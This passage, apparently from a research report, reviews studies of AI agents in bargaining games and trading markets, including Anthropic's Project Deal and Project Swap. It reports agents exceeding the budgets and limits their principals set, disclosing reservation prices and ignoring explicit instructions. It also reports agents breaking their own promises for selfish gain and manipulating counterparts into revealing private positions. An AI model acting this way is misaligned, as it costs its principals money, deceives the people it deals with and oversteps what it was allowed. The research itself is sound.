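Neither trend holds across the whole product range. The cooperation rate rose from 23.0% in OpenAI's larger GPT-5.3 to 48.4% in its successor, GPT-5.4, and fell from 56.2% in Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% in version 3.1. A firm therefore can't use a developer's past trend to predict how an upgrade will change cooperation.

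When a firm moves from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, cooperation falls about eightfold and defection nearly doubles, which is a large change for a buyer who notices only a new version number. Affonso overstates the change by warning that the new model would defect 33 times more often. The 33-fold figure is the fall in cooperation between GPT-4o Mini and the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

### Cooperative models and hard bargaining

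One standard test of whether a model gives up money it could have kept is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a split of, say, 100 tokens. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. If both players care only about money, the responder should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer a single token. But *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) notes that people frequently reject positive offers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) explains that such a rejection can be rational for someone who values fairness as well as money.

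A generous offer in an ultimatum game is hard to interpret because the responder can refuse it. A proposer who offers 45 tokens may want to be fair, or may expect a low offer to be refused. In the dictator game the responder can't refuse, so fear of refusal can't explain a generous offer. In Affonso's ultimatum games, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%, compared with a human average of 40%. If the responder would have refused a much lower offer, the models didn't clearly give up money they could have kept.

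Affonso also used a demand game in which two players each name a share of 100 tokens at the same time. Each gets what it named unless the two shares add up to more than 100, in which case both get nothing. When models played each other, they demanded between 32% and 51% on average, regardless of how much they cooperated elsewhere. Affonso concludes that cooperation and toughness in bargaining are separate traits.

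The evidence for this is weaker for the most cooperative models, because the frontier models never bargained with other models in the study. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% in this game and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which fits poorly with complete independence. Low demands are also not necessarily generous, because if two agents each ask for 32 of the 100 tokens, nobody gets the remaining 36. By contrast, when a buyer's agent settles at 85 but could have paid 70, the seller gets the extra 15.

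### Paying when nobody gains

A stricter test lets the agent spend money without helping anyone. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on five models. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a stated probability that a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings.

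An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 units unless the catastrophe strikes. Paying is therefore better for the group only when the risk is above 50%. At a risk of zero there is nothing to prevent, so a contribution costs the player money and benefits nobody. Neither a preference for cooperation nor caution about risk can explain a contribution in that case.

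Four of the five models contributed anyway. The table shows the average total contribution per player at zero risk when all six players were copies of the same model.

| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, only own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
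| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The original prompt called the pool a climate account and said the group must reach the target, but gave the player no goal. Removing the moral language changed little. Stating that only the player's own cash mattered almost ended contributions from Claude Haiku and Gemini, so they seem to have paid earlier because they interpreted reaching the target as the task. Grok kept paying nearly everything it had. Huynh and colleagues tried only one version of the goal sentence, so they can't say whether a different explicit goal would have had the same effect.

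The instruction was less effective once there was some risk. At a 10% risk, a player who keeps all 40 units ends up with at least 36 on average, while one who pays the equal share is left with 20. Claude Haiku and Gemini still paid about 20 units, even with the goal stated. Extreme caution could explain this, but when Huynh and colleagues asked in separate calls which plan had the higher average payoff, both models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk. With the same prompt, their contributions stayed about the same across risk levels. With the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying the equal share at high risk.

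In simpler games, too, a model can fail to act on its own conclusions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 mini's choices with the best response to the move the model predicted its opponent would make. The best response would have earned more in 8.5% of trials when each player had two options, and in 28.1% when each had three. Adding just one option made these mistakes much more common, and a real contract involves many more options than these games.

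Huynh and colleagues also found that some models kept paying into the pool after it had reached its target. They grouped each model with five scripted partners who always paid the maximum, so the pool filled quickly. Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna then stopped paying almost completely, but Qwen3-235B contributed another 8.1 units on average and Grok another 16.2. Neither model gained anything from these extra payments, though some of them may have been arithmetic errors, since the prompt did not show the running total.

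Qwen also lost money by holding back. It played with five partners who each paid 2 units every round. Qwen paid 2 for nine rounds and then nothing, which left the pool 2 units short. With a 90% risk of losing the 22 units it had kept, those units were worth 2.2 on average, while one more payment would have secured 20. Huynh and colleagues report that Qwen's last-round refusals depended on the round number, not on how much was in the pool. Defecting in the last round is right in the prisoner's dilemma but can lose an agent most of its money here, so an agent that does it isn't necessarily calculating well.

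### The same game in different units

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number does not change which action is best. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it changes how models play. Five models each played against copies of themselves in a total of 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. The prompts presented the payoffs as penalties and told the agents to keep their own total low. The game had ten versions, with the largest penalty ranging from 0.1 to 10,000.

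All five models behaved differently when the units changed. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, GPT-5.4 Nano's from 44% to 68%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 37% to 45%. The curves had different shapes, so larger numbers do not consistently make agents more generous. A stable preference for fairness seems unlikely to produce such swings. A test with payoffs of 3 and 5 may therefore be of little use in predicting how the same agent will treat an invoice for 30,000.

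Within each model, the swing was also about twice as large in the most sensitive of five languages as in the least sensitive. Language itself may not be the cause, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties but then told the agents to maximise a reward.

Han and colleagues also gave each agent a one-line personality. When the numbers were very small, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. This may be partly because the game was described as a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect could be one who confesses. A principal can't assume that an adjective in the prompt will change an agent's behavior in the intended way.

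### Breaking promises for gain

The same kinds of model can also readily take money at someone else's expense. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models what they and the other players had publicly announced, then let them choose their actions in private. Across six single-round games, the models acted differently from what they had announced in 56.6% of scenarios.

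In one game, each player has 5 tokens and can put them in a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. If three players promise all their tokens and keep their word, each ends up with 7.5. A player who secretly keeps all 5 gets 10, and the other two get 5 each. Shi and colleagues call breaking a promise this way a selfish deviation, because it benefits the player and harms the group. The models made selfish deviations in 38.4% of the cases that allowed one. When they could gain without harming the group, they did so in 72.9% of cases.

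So the models distinguished to some extent between harmless and harmful gains, even though the prompt told them to maximise their payout. They also made choices that helped neither themselves nor the group in 19.3% of the cases where that was possible. Some of those may have been gambles that other players would break their own promises, but others look like errors.

Shi and colleagues assigned the promises behind the 56.6% figure, so the models were breaking commitments they had not chosen, and many of the deviations hurt nobody. The figure is therefore not a general rate of dishonesty. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, let agents make their own promises in a repeated game and found far fewer broken ones. Qwen Plus broke 13.3% of its explicit promises to contribute, about ten times the rate of any other model. Players in a repeated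 game have a reason to protect their reputations, which may explain part of the difference between the studies. Most of the models in the repeated game deceived more often when punishment became anonymous.

The goal stated in the prompt may also matter a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano had very different cooperation rates in Affonso's study, 69.0% and 1.5%, but broke promises at almost the same rate in Shi and colleagues' games, 56.6% and 55.5%. The games differ too much for a direct comparison, but a model that cooperates when its prompt gives no goal may behave quite differently when told to maximise its payout.

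### Do the models just recognise the game?

The prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game appear in many textbooks, so a model might repeat a familiar answer instead of showing how it would handle a purchase. The names of the options can trigger such an answer. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four older open models play 50 rounds against copies of themselves. When the options were named Cooperate and Defect and the models had to answer immediately, the three larger models cooperated every time. With neutral labels, they no longer did.

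Affonso's neutral letters guard against that effect, but a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes disguised versions of tic-tac-toe and Nim, a game of removing objects from piles. Models often identified the games from their rules. They also played about equally well with and without the disguise, so their errors probably didn't come from misremembering familiar positions.

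A better safeguard is to change the payoffs so that a memorised answer would be wrong. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did this with 48 randomly generated games and neutral labels. The models no longer cooperated rigidly, but they did not become good strategists. The best came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the games, and Llama-3-70B never did. Huynh and colleagues' zero-risk condition is similar, because the equal split that suits the ordinary version of their game is pure waste there.

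The objection therefore weakens any claim that a 70% cooperation rate predicts how much an agent will give away in procurement. It matters much less for comparisons that change only the instructions or the risk, because recognition alone doesn't explain why adding one sentence reduced Claude Haiku's contribution from 18.0 units to 0.3.

### Is forgoing money a defect?

The simple case for yes is that the money belongs to the principal, so an agent that gives it away is being generous at someone else's expense. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that under agency law, a human agent's duty of loyalty includes passing on all the benefits of its actions to the principal. An AI agent that deprives the principal of a gain by putting its own values first would fall short of that standard. Models may also be too kind to counterparts. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that developers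 have designed agents mainly to help the person they are talking to, who in a negotiation is on the other side. A counterpart who learns that an agent always cooperates in the last round of a repeated game can defect and take 5 points while the agent gets 0.

Many principals don't want the best possible price in every deal. A manufacturer may accept a slightly worse price to keep a small supplier in business, and a private seller may not want to mislead a buyer. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) allows for this by defining loyalty as never agreeing to terms worse than the principal's limit, and reporting the surplus separately. By that definition, a buyer's agent with a limit of 100 is loyal if it pays 85, even if it could have paid 70. This leaves principals free to be fair, but an agent that concedes out of habit would also count as loyal.

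Cooperation can also be more profitable. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, two agents that always cooperate earn 30 points each, while two that always defect earn 10. GPT-5 Nano's near-constant defection would lose money for a business that depends on repeat orders, even though defecting never gives up points in a single round. Agents can also reason explicitly about such long-run gains. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent calculated before the third round of an auction game that continuing to bid low would pay more in the long run than retaliating against a slightly higher bid. Its prompt had suggested this strategy, so this is evidence that the agent could follow it, but not that it would think of it unprompted.

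Cooperation that benefits both agents may hurt someone else. The seller earns less when buyers cooperate by bidding low, and customers pay more when competing sellers don't undercut each other even though it would be profitable.

Whether a concession is a problem therefore depends largely on whether the principal chose it. A company that decides to give up 2% for better supplier relations knows what its policy costs. If the same 2% comes from a model's default behavior, nobody has decided it is worth paying, and the next version may concede nothing or 10%. Grok's payments at zero risk are a defect on any view, because they violated an explicit instruction and benefited nobody. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation in the last round is harder to judge, since Affonso's prompt did not ask it to maximize its points.

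## How far does the result depend on the counterpart?

Claude Opus 4.6's rate of cooperation in repeated games depended heavily on its opponents, and the split in Liang and Xu's supply chain negotiations depended on which two models were paired. But nobody owned or wanted the products in those negotiations. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded people's own belongings and some of those people were randomly assigned a model.

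### A week of trading among colleagues

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office each received a $100 budget and an agent to trade for them. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers went into their agents' instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

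Four versions of the market ran in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only the deals from one all-Opus market were carried out, and participants didn't learn which market it was until they had answered a survey about all four. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and their owners then met to exchange the goods.

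The comparison between models comes from the two mixed markets, whose deals nobody carried out. That matters less because the participants gave their instructions before trading began and could not step in afterwards. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Opus also got better prices, with an average of $3.64 more for the 44 items that it sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

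A seller could also get a higher price by facing a weaker buyer, so Anthropic estimated the effects of the seller's and the buyer's model together. The estimate uses all 782 deals in the four markets and compares each item's price with its price in the other markets, so differences between items, such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, don't affect the result. Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Each effect is 12% to 13% of the average price of $20.05. If the models were equally good, chance would produce gaps this large about 3% of the time for sellers and 1.5% for buyers.

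These estimates cover only items that sold. If Opus was better at picking out promising buyers and sellers, the estimates overstate how much better it haggled. The simple averages are even less reliable because Haiku and Opus buyers didn't buy the same things. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. For the same item, the estimated extra cost of buying with Haiku instead of Opus is less than half that gap.

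The two estimates together also imply a price for each pairing, if the effects simply add up.

| Seller | Buyer | Price compared with two Opus agents |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Haiku | $2.45 higher |
| Haiku | Opus | $2.68 lower |
| Haiku | Haiku | $0.23 lower |

Two Haiku agents would therefore settle on almost the same price as two Opus agents. A firm that tested Haiku only against other Haiku agents would see nothing wrong with its prices, but would start losing money when its customers used Opus.

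### Did the losers notice?

The result apparently doesn't depend much on the counterpart. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Opus users were 0.2 points more satisfied on a similar scale, but chance could easily explain the difference. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

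The evidence that people can't tell the difference is weaker than these numbers suggest. Participants preferred Opus by 17 to 11, but the usual statistical test would have ruled out chance only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred it. The fairness average could also hide a real difference if one end of the scale stood for the buyer and the other for the seller, because an Opus agent's advantage in one role would cancel its advantage in the other. The stakes were also low. An average participant took part in about five deals in the real market, so at roughly $2.50 a deal the weaker model would cost them perhaps $14. They might sensibly overlook that loss if the Haiku agent found something they really wanted.

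However, these participants saw the results of all four markets before ranking them. An ordinary user sees one deal and has nothing to compare it with, so a disadvantage of this size would be harder to spot.

The setting was also friendly. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and one asked for an agent that would come across as "nice and not a haggler". Anthropic notes that agents working for corporations may have very different incentives. Both models came from the same developer, so the price gap is weak evidence of how either would do against an unfamiliar agent.

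### Equal averages, different bargainers

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people, language models and purpose-built programs in the same game. Three players each start with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other color, between 10 cents and $1. Someone who values blue chips at 20 cents can therefore gain by selling them to someone who values them at 90 cents. Each player proposes three trades, such as six red chips for eight green ones, and the other two accept or refuse. If both accept, the software picks one of them at random to complete the trade.

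The 216 people in the experiment kept their gains as real money. Qian and colleagues then gave the same starting positions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent in this game is a conventional program that assigns probabilities to the other players' private values and updates them after every acceptance or refusal. It proposes whichever trade has the highest expected gain for itself. The benchmark is the largest total gain that someone who knew every player's values could achieve without leaving any player worse off.

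The table shows the results with three colors of chip.

| Players | Share of possible surplus | Proposer's average gain from an accepted offer | Chips given per chip requested in accepted offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o and the people did about equally well in total. People tended to propose trades of roughly one chip for one chip, which looks fair, but other people often refused them. GPT-4o offered many chips for a few, and the copies of itself it traded with usually accepted. It was instructed to make as much money as possible and never to propose a losing trade. Gemini had the same instructions, but it lost an average of 31 cents on each of its accepted offers in the two-color game.

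Every group in the experiment contained only one kind of player, so when a GPT-4o agent made a generous offer, another GPT-4o agent received it and the group's total didn't suffer. An agent that gives too much when it proposes gets the money back when its copies propose, but it won't get it back from a less generous counterpart.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two agents split a surplus of 40, as in the sale of the machine, and each is equally likely to make the only offer. A generous agent offers 30 and keeps 10. An even-handed agent offers 20 and refuses anything less. A demanding agent offers 10. The generous and demanding agents both accept 10 or more. The table gives the average earnings of the agent named in each row.

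| | Against generous | Against even-handed | Against demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Even-handed | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| Demanding | 30 | 10 | 20 |

All three agents average 20 against copies of themselves, so their self-play scores don't distinguish them. The generous agent earns half as much against the demanding agent as it does against its own copy. When the demanding agent makes an offer to the even-handed agent, the offer fails and both earn nothing that round.

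The Bayesian agents' 80% may depend just as much on the other players, who were copies of themselves. The agents assume that other players will accept any trade that leaves them even slightly better off. This was true of the copies, but people often turn down small gains that seem unfair. Qian and colleagues did not run mixed groups, so nobody knows how any of these kinds of player would have done against the others. Both language models also date from 2024, and the game allowed no conversation. Results for agents that post prices also depend on the pricing programs their rivals use.

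### Weak agents in consumer deals

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) did pair different models with each other in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Nine models, all now old, bought and sold electronics, vehicles and homes. Both sides knew the real retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

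Zhu and colleagues measured how much a weaker model loses when it bargains with a stronger one. They paired DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, with GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models, and compared the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. When the weaker model was buying, it paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when buying from its own copy. When the weaker model was selling, it received 7% to 14% less, or 9.5% less on average.

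The percentages for the sellers' losses are changes in price, although Zhu and colleagues describe them as lost profit and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) repeats that description. The effect on profit would be much larger. For example, a seller with costs of 60 that gets 86 instead of 100 loses 14% of its revenue and 35% of its profit. The average payment was more than $1.4 million, so expensive homes affect these figures far more than phones do.

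The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model shifted the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model shifted it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. One likely reason is that haggling started from the retail price, so prices mostly moved down, and how far they fell depended on how firmly the seller resisted. In Project Deal, where participants set their own asking prices, the buyer's and seller's models mattered about equally.

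Some buyers also went over their budgets. In Stanford HAI's example, an agent with $500 to spend on a $1,000 iPhone agreed to pay $900. Overall, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. o3, a much stronger bargainer than GPT-4o-mini, exceeded its budget more often, in 2.7% of cases compared with 0.4%. All of these violations happened when the budget was below the retail price.

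Larger budgets caused the opposite problem. Buyers tended to take the first price that fell within the limit, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom. Some buyers paid more than the listed price. Often the seller had asked about the budget early on, and the buyer had disclosed it despite being instructed not to unless necessary. The seller then quoted a price close to that figure. Shah and colleagues found a similar weakness in sellers running on small OpenAI models, which often revealed their lowest acceptable price early and against instructions. A principal who writes a generous limit into the prompt may therefore pay a higher price. A payment system that enforces the limit separately would prevent overspending without giving the agent a number to disclose.

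Later work by Liang and Xu suggests that the best models now make outright losing deals much less often, but that the side with the weaker model is still at a disadvantage. A model's rank was a poorer guide to the outcome when the two sides used models from different providers.

*TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests 13 models against the same scripted counterparts, which come from six families with different behavior. The counterparts' average price in the early rounds barely varied across models, so differences in the results come mostly from the models. Twelve of the 13 got better terms as sellers than as buyers, though they closed slightly fewer deals as sellers. A model with a good record as a seller therefore still needs a separate test as a buyer.

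Understanding the counterpart may not be enough for an agent to avoid these losses. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that agents could work out what the other side cared about but didn't reliably use it for their own benefit. With both Qwen and DeepSeek models, when only the seller had information about the buyer's priorities, the buyer's result improved and the seller's got slightly worse. The sellers used the information to accommodate the buyer without asking for enough in return. Similarly, the better-informed agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' grocery negotiations ended up with less than half the surplus.

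### Agents facing people

Walmart's negotiating chatbot bargains with people at its suppliers, and Muse answers human buyers on Facebook, but most of the research pairs agents with other agents. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) report one of the most direct experiments on people bargaining with language models, and they note that few such experiments have been done.

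In one experiment, 78 students in Osaka divided 100 points, either with each other or with GPT-5.4. The two sides took turns making offers for up to three rounds. With each delay, the first proposer's points lost 40% of their value and the responder's lost 60%. If both cared only about points, the first proposer could keep all 100 in round three, which is worth 60 to that player in round two. The responder would therefore have to offer 60 in round two and keep 40. Those 40 points are worth only 16 to the responder in round one, so the first offer should be 16.

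GPT-5.4 offered 40 in 253 of its 260 opening offers. This gives up 24 points when the counterpart accepts any profitable offer. It may be close to the right offer for people, though, because people refuse low offers, and the students offered each other 41.7 on average. The students accepted 86% of the model's opening offers in the ordinary condition. Since the model almost never offered less than 40, the experiment can't show whether they would have accepted 35.

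The students were less generous to the model than to each other, offering it 38.2 points on average. They accepted offers below 50 about as often from the model (86%) as from a person (85%). In another condition, the model's earnings could go to a participant. This is closer to commercial use, where an agent bargains for someone. The students then accepted 98% of the model's offers below 50, but they did not offer it more. Fu and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to concern for the other person. But the researchers had told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so some may have accepted hoping to benefit themselves.

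People may also treat an AI agent worse simply because it is an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) tested this with 2,234 participants in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*. Groups of three divided 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split and leave out the third. The screen labeled each opponent as human or AI, but a person made every decision.

In mixed groups, players labeled as AI earned about 18% less per round. Players labeled as human who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labeled as AI were also slightly less likely to be part of the final agreement, but most of the earnings gap came from their smaller shares. The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners, or when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person.

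So an agent that does well against other agents may get worse terms from people, even if it bargains the same way. How much worse is uncertain, because the 18% comes from one stylised game with an online American sample, and real agents may behave in ways that change how people respond to them.

People also react to how an agent bargains. In *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025), students and professional negotiators played suppliers against a buyer built on ChatGPT. A competitive version won larger discounts and better payment terms than a collaborative one, and finished sooner. But suppliers trusted it less, were less satisfied with the outcome and were less keen to deal with it again. They also became more insistent and intimidating themselves. A firm that compared the two versions only on price would choose the competitive one, even if it depended on those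 suppliers for years.

High agreement rates may also not carry over to bargaining with people. In Liang and Xu's study, agents bargaining with their own copies reached agreement almost every time, and they rarely faced a counterpart who lost patience and left. *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), an early experiment in which people haggled with a language model over a car, found that only about 60% of the talks ended in a deal and that people broke off about another 20%. The model was much older and the task different, so these figures don't predict how often current agents would reach a deal with people.

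Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which human retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with suppliers run by language models. In most conditions the outcomes resembled those between people, but the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) call the evidence mixed on whether people respond to an AI negotiator as they would to a person. They suggest using large experiments between agents to find patterns and smaller ones with people to check them.

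None of these experiments had people bargain with an agent over their own goods and money. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Deng, 2026), a field experiment registered in February, comes closer. Participants contact real sellers on Xianyu and bargain with different amounts of AI help, from information to advice on strategy, and different degrees of human involvement.

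## Which matters more, the model or the instructions?

The evidence on whether the model or the instructions matter more appears to conflict. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the stronger model got better prices, but instructions such as "negotiate hard and lowball at first" barely mattered, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Anthropic's next market experiment also found that the model mattered more. In other studies, however, small changes to the prompt had large effects. In Huynh and colleagues' pool game, one sentence about the agent's goal nearly eliminated Claude Haiku 4.5's pointless payments. In Liang and Xu's study, changing the level of patience specified in the prompt shifted the split between flagship agents more than swapping the models' roles did.

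The answer affects who gains from these agents. People can buy an advantage if the model matters most, but they need to know what to ask for if the instructions do. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, gives the views of Michelle Vaccaro, who studies AI negotiation at Harvard Business School. She thinks capable models could give expert bargaining to people who have no time to learn it and can't afford to hire someone, but warns that they could widen inequalities if the best-resourced people are the main users of the strongest agents.

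### Trading books in six offices

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Employees in six offices each brought in a book they wanted to give away and told Claude in a short chat what they liked to read. Each employee's Claude agent then bargained with the others on an open trading floor. The aim was to get every participant a book to enjoy over the summer.

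An agent can only do this well if it knows its person's taste, and Anthropic measured that knowledge separately from the trading. Participants ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each person's ranking with the agent's. After a five-minute chat, the two rankings agreed on which book was better in 61% of the 45 possible pairs.

Random guessing would get 50% of the pairs right, so the chat added about five correct pairs out of 45. Anthropic calls this result surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree, is 0.22 here. It is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so it is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones.

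Suppose an agent holds one of the ten books and another agent offers a different one in exchange. For a typical pair, the first agent will be wrong about which book its person would prefer almost four times in ten. Such a mistake matters little when the person likes both books about equally, and we can't tell from the 61% how many of the errors were of that kind. Better haggling can't correct these errors, because an agent with the wrong ranking could bargain well and still end up with the book its person likes less.

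Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they didn't know enough about the participants. This fits Shahidi and colleagues' prediction that better models will leave much of the problem of unstated preferences unsolved. It also suggests that a longer interview could have helped participants more than a better negotiator, although this is an inference from Anthropic's summary of what went wrong.

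An agent could also ask questions during the negotiation. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic is considering how often agents should check with their users while they bargain. The company has also explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and rules. Anthropic declined to comment on the report. Such a document could settle a dispute over what the user had authorised, but it would not record a preference the user never thought to mention.

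Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions, which it set itself. The re-runs are better evidence about instructions than Project Deal, where participants chose their own. People who ask for a hard bargainer may also own different things or set higher asking prices, which makes the effect of the instruction hard to isolate. Anthropic still found that an agent's model affected its negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did.

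Agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better, according to 凤凰网. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately made concessions, even accepting books they ranked lower so that every agent could get one. The tough agents may have benefited from these concessions. If so, toughness would help less in a market where every agent was tough.

These concessions are easier to interpret than most of the cooperation in the repeated games, because the agents knowingly accepted something worse to help the others. It is less clear that they did anything wrong, since the event was meant to give everyone a book, and many employees would happily take their third choice so that a colleague didn't leave with nothing. But a purchasing agent that did the same for a stranger would be giving away its principal's money.

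### A competition between prompts

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) kept the model the same and had people compete to write the best prompt for it. The 253 participants came from more than 50 countries and had varying experience of negotiation and AI. They first tested prompts on the sale of a used lamp, then saw how their agents did in an unfamiliar negotiation over a used table. They had five more days to experiment before submitting a final prompt. The first version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, and PYMNTS later reported a total of more than 180,000.

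In the final round, every agent bargained with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer. A better chair price for the buyer was a worse one for the seller. The tenancy and the job involved several issues, so the agents could also create value by trading concessions. For example, a tenant who doesn't mind a long lease might accept one in return for a lower rent.

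GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on self-interest. After each negotiation, the agents rated their satisfaction with it. The table shows how the results varied with prompt style.

| Outcome | Warmer prompts | More dominant prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of talks ending in a deal | Higher | No clear effect |
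| Value claimed when there was a deal | Lower | Higher |
| Value created when there was a deal | No clear effect | Lower |
| Value claimed in all multi-issue talks, including failures | Higher | No clear effect |
| Counterpart's satisfaction | Higher | No clear effect |

Warm agents got worse terms in the deals they made, but they made more deals, which can leave them better off overall. In a hypothetical case, a warm agent that closes 80% of its talks and gains 18 from each deal averages 14.4 per negotiation, while a tough agent that closes 60% and gains 22 averages 13.2. PYMNTS's summary says that warm agents consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones, which is true on some measures but not for the terms of completed deals.

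The advantage of warmth also depends on how often talks fail. If both agents in the example closed 99% of their talks, the tough one would lead by 21.8 to 17.8. Liang and Xu's agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time, while the best overall agent in the competition did so 81% of the time, which was among the highest rates there. Warmth may therefore help an agent less if its talks almost always succeed, since it would still get worse terms but have few failures left to avoid. This is only an inference, because the two studies used different tasks and models, and Vaccaro and colleagues reminded their agents that they could walk away.

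The results for warmth are also correlations across prompts written by different people. Someone who writes a warm prompt may write a better one in other ways too, so adding friendly phrases to an existing prompt might do much less. The AI satisfaction ratings are a rough guide to how people would feel about the same agents. In a separate part of the competition, 259 people bargained with the agents in 1,550 negotiations, and the correlation between human and AI ratings was 0.54.

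Some of the most successful prompts combined the two styles. PYMNTS describes one called "Therapist 2.0", which instructed the agent to build rapport first and then claim value using whatever it had learned. It did well on deals, value creation and counterpart satisfaction. Counterparts routinely walked away from an agent that was told only winning mattered.

The overall winner, "NegoMate", succeeded more because of its preparation than its tone. Its prompt used chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before acting. Before each negotiation, the agent had to work out its goals, the value of every item, its acceptable price range and when it would walk away. It also had to consider what the counterpart probably wanted and compare several strategies. NegoMate ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for counterpart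 satisfaction. The agent that claimed the most value manipulated its counterparts into revealing their private positions and ranked in the bottom 4% for counterpart satisfaction.

With the model held constant, better prompts reliably produced better results. Vaccaro and colleagues used results from the preliminary round to simulate the competition 1,000 times at each of several sample sizes. Typically, 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were enough for the same prompt to win at least 95% of the time.

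But the competition can't show whether prompts matter more than models, because every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. Vaccaro and colleagues chose it partly because it had followed prompts more faithfully than other OpenAI models in pilot tests. That was sensible for comparing prompts, but the prompts probably affected behavior more than they would have with a model that had stronger default tendencies.

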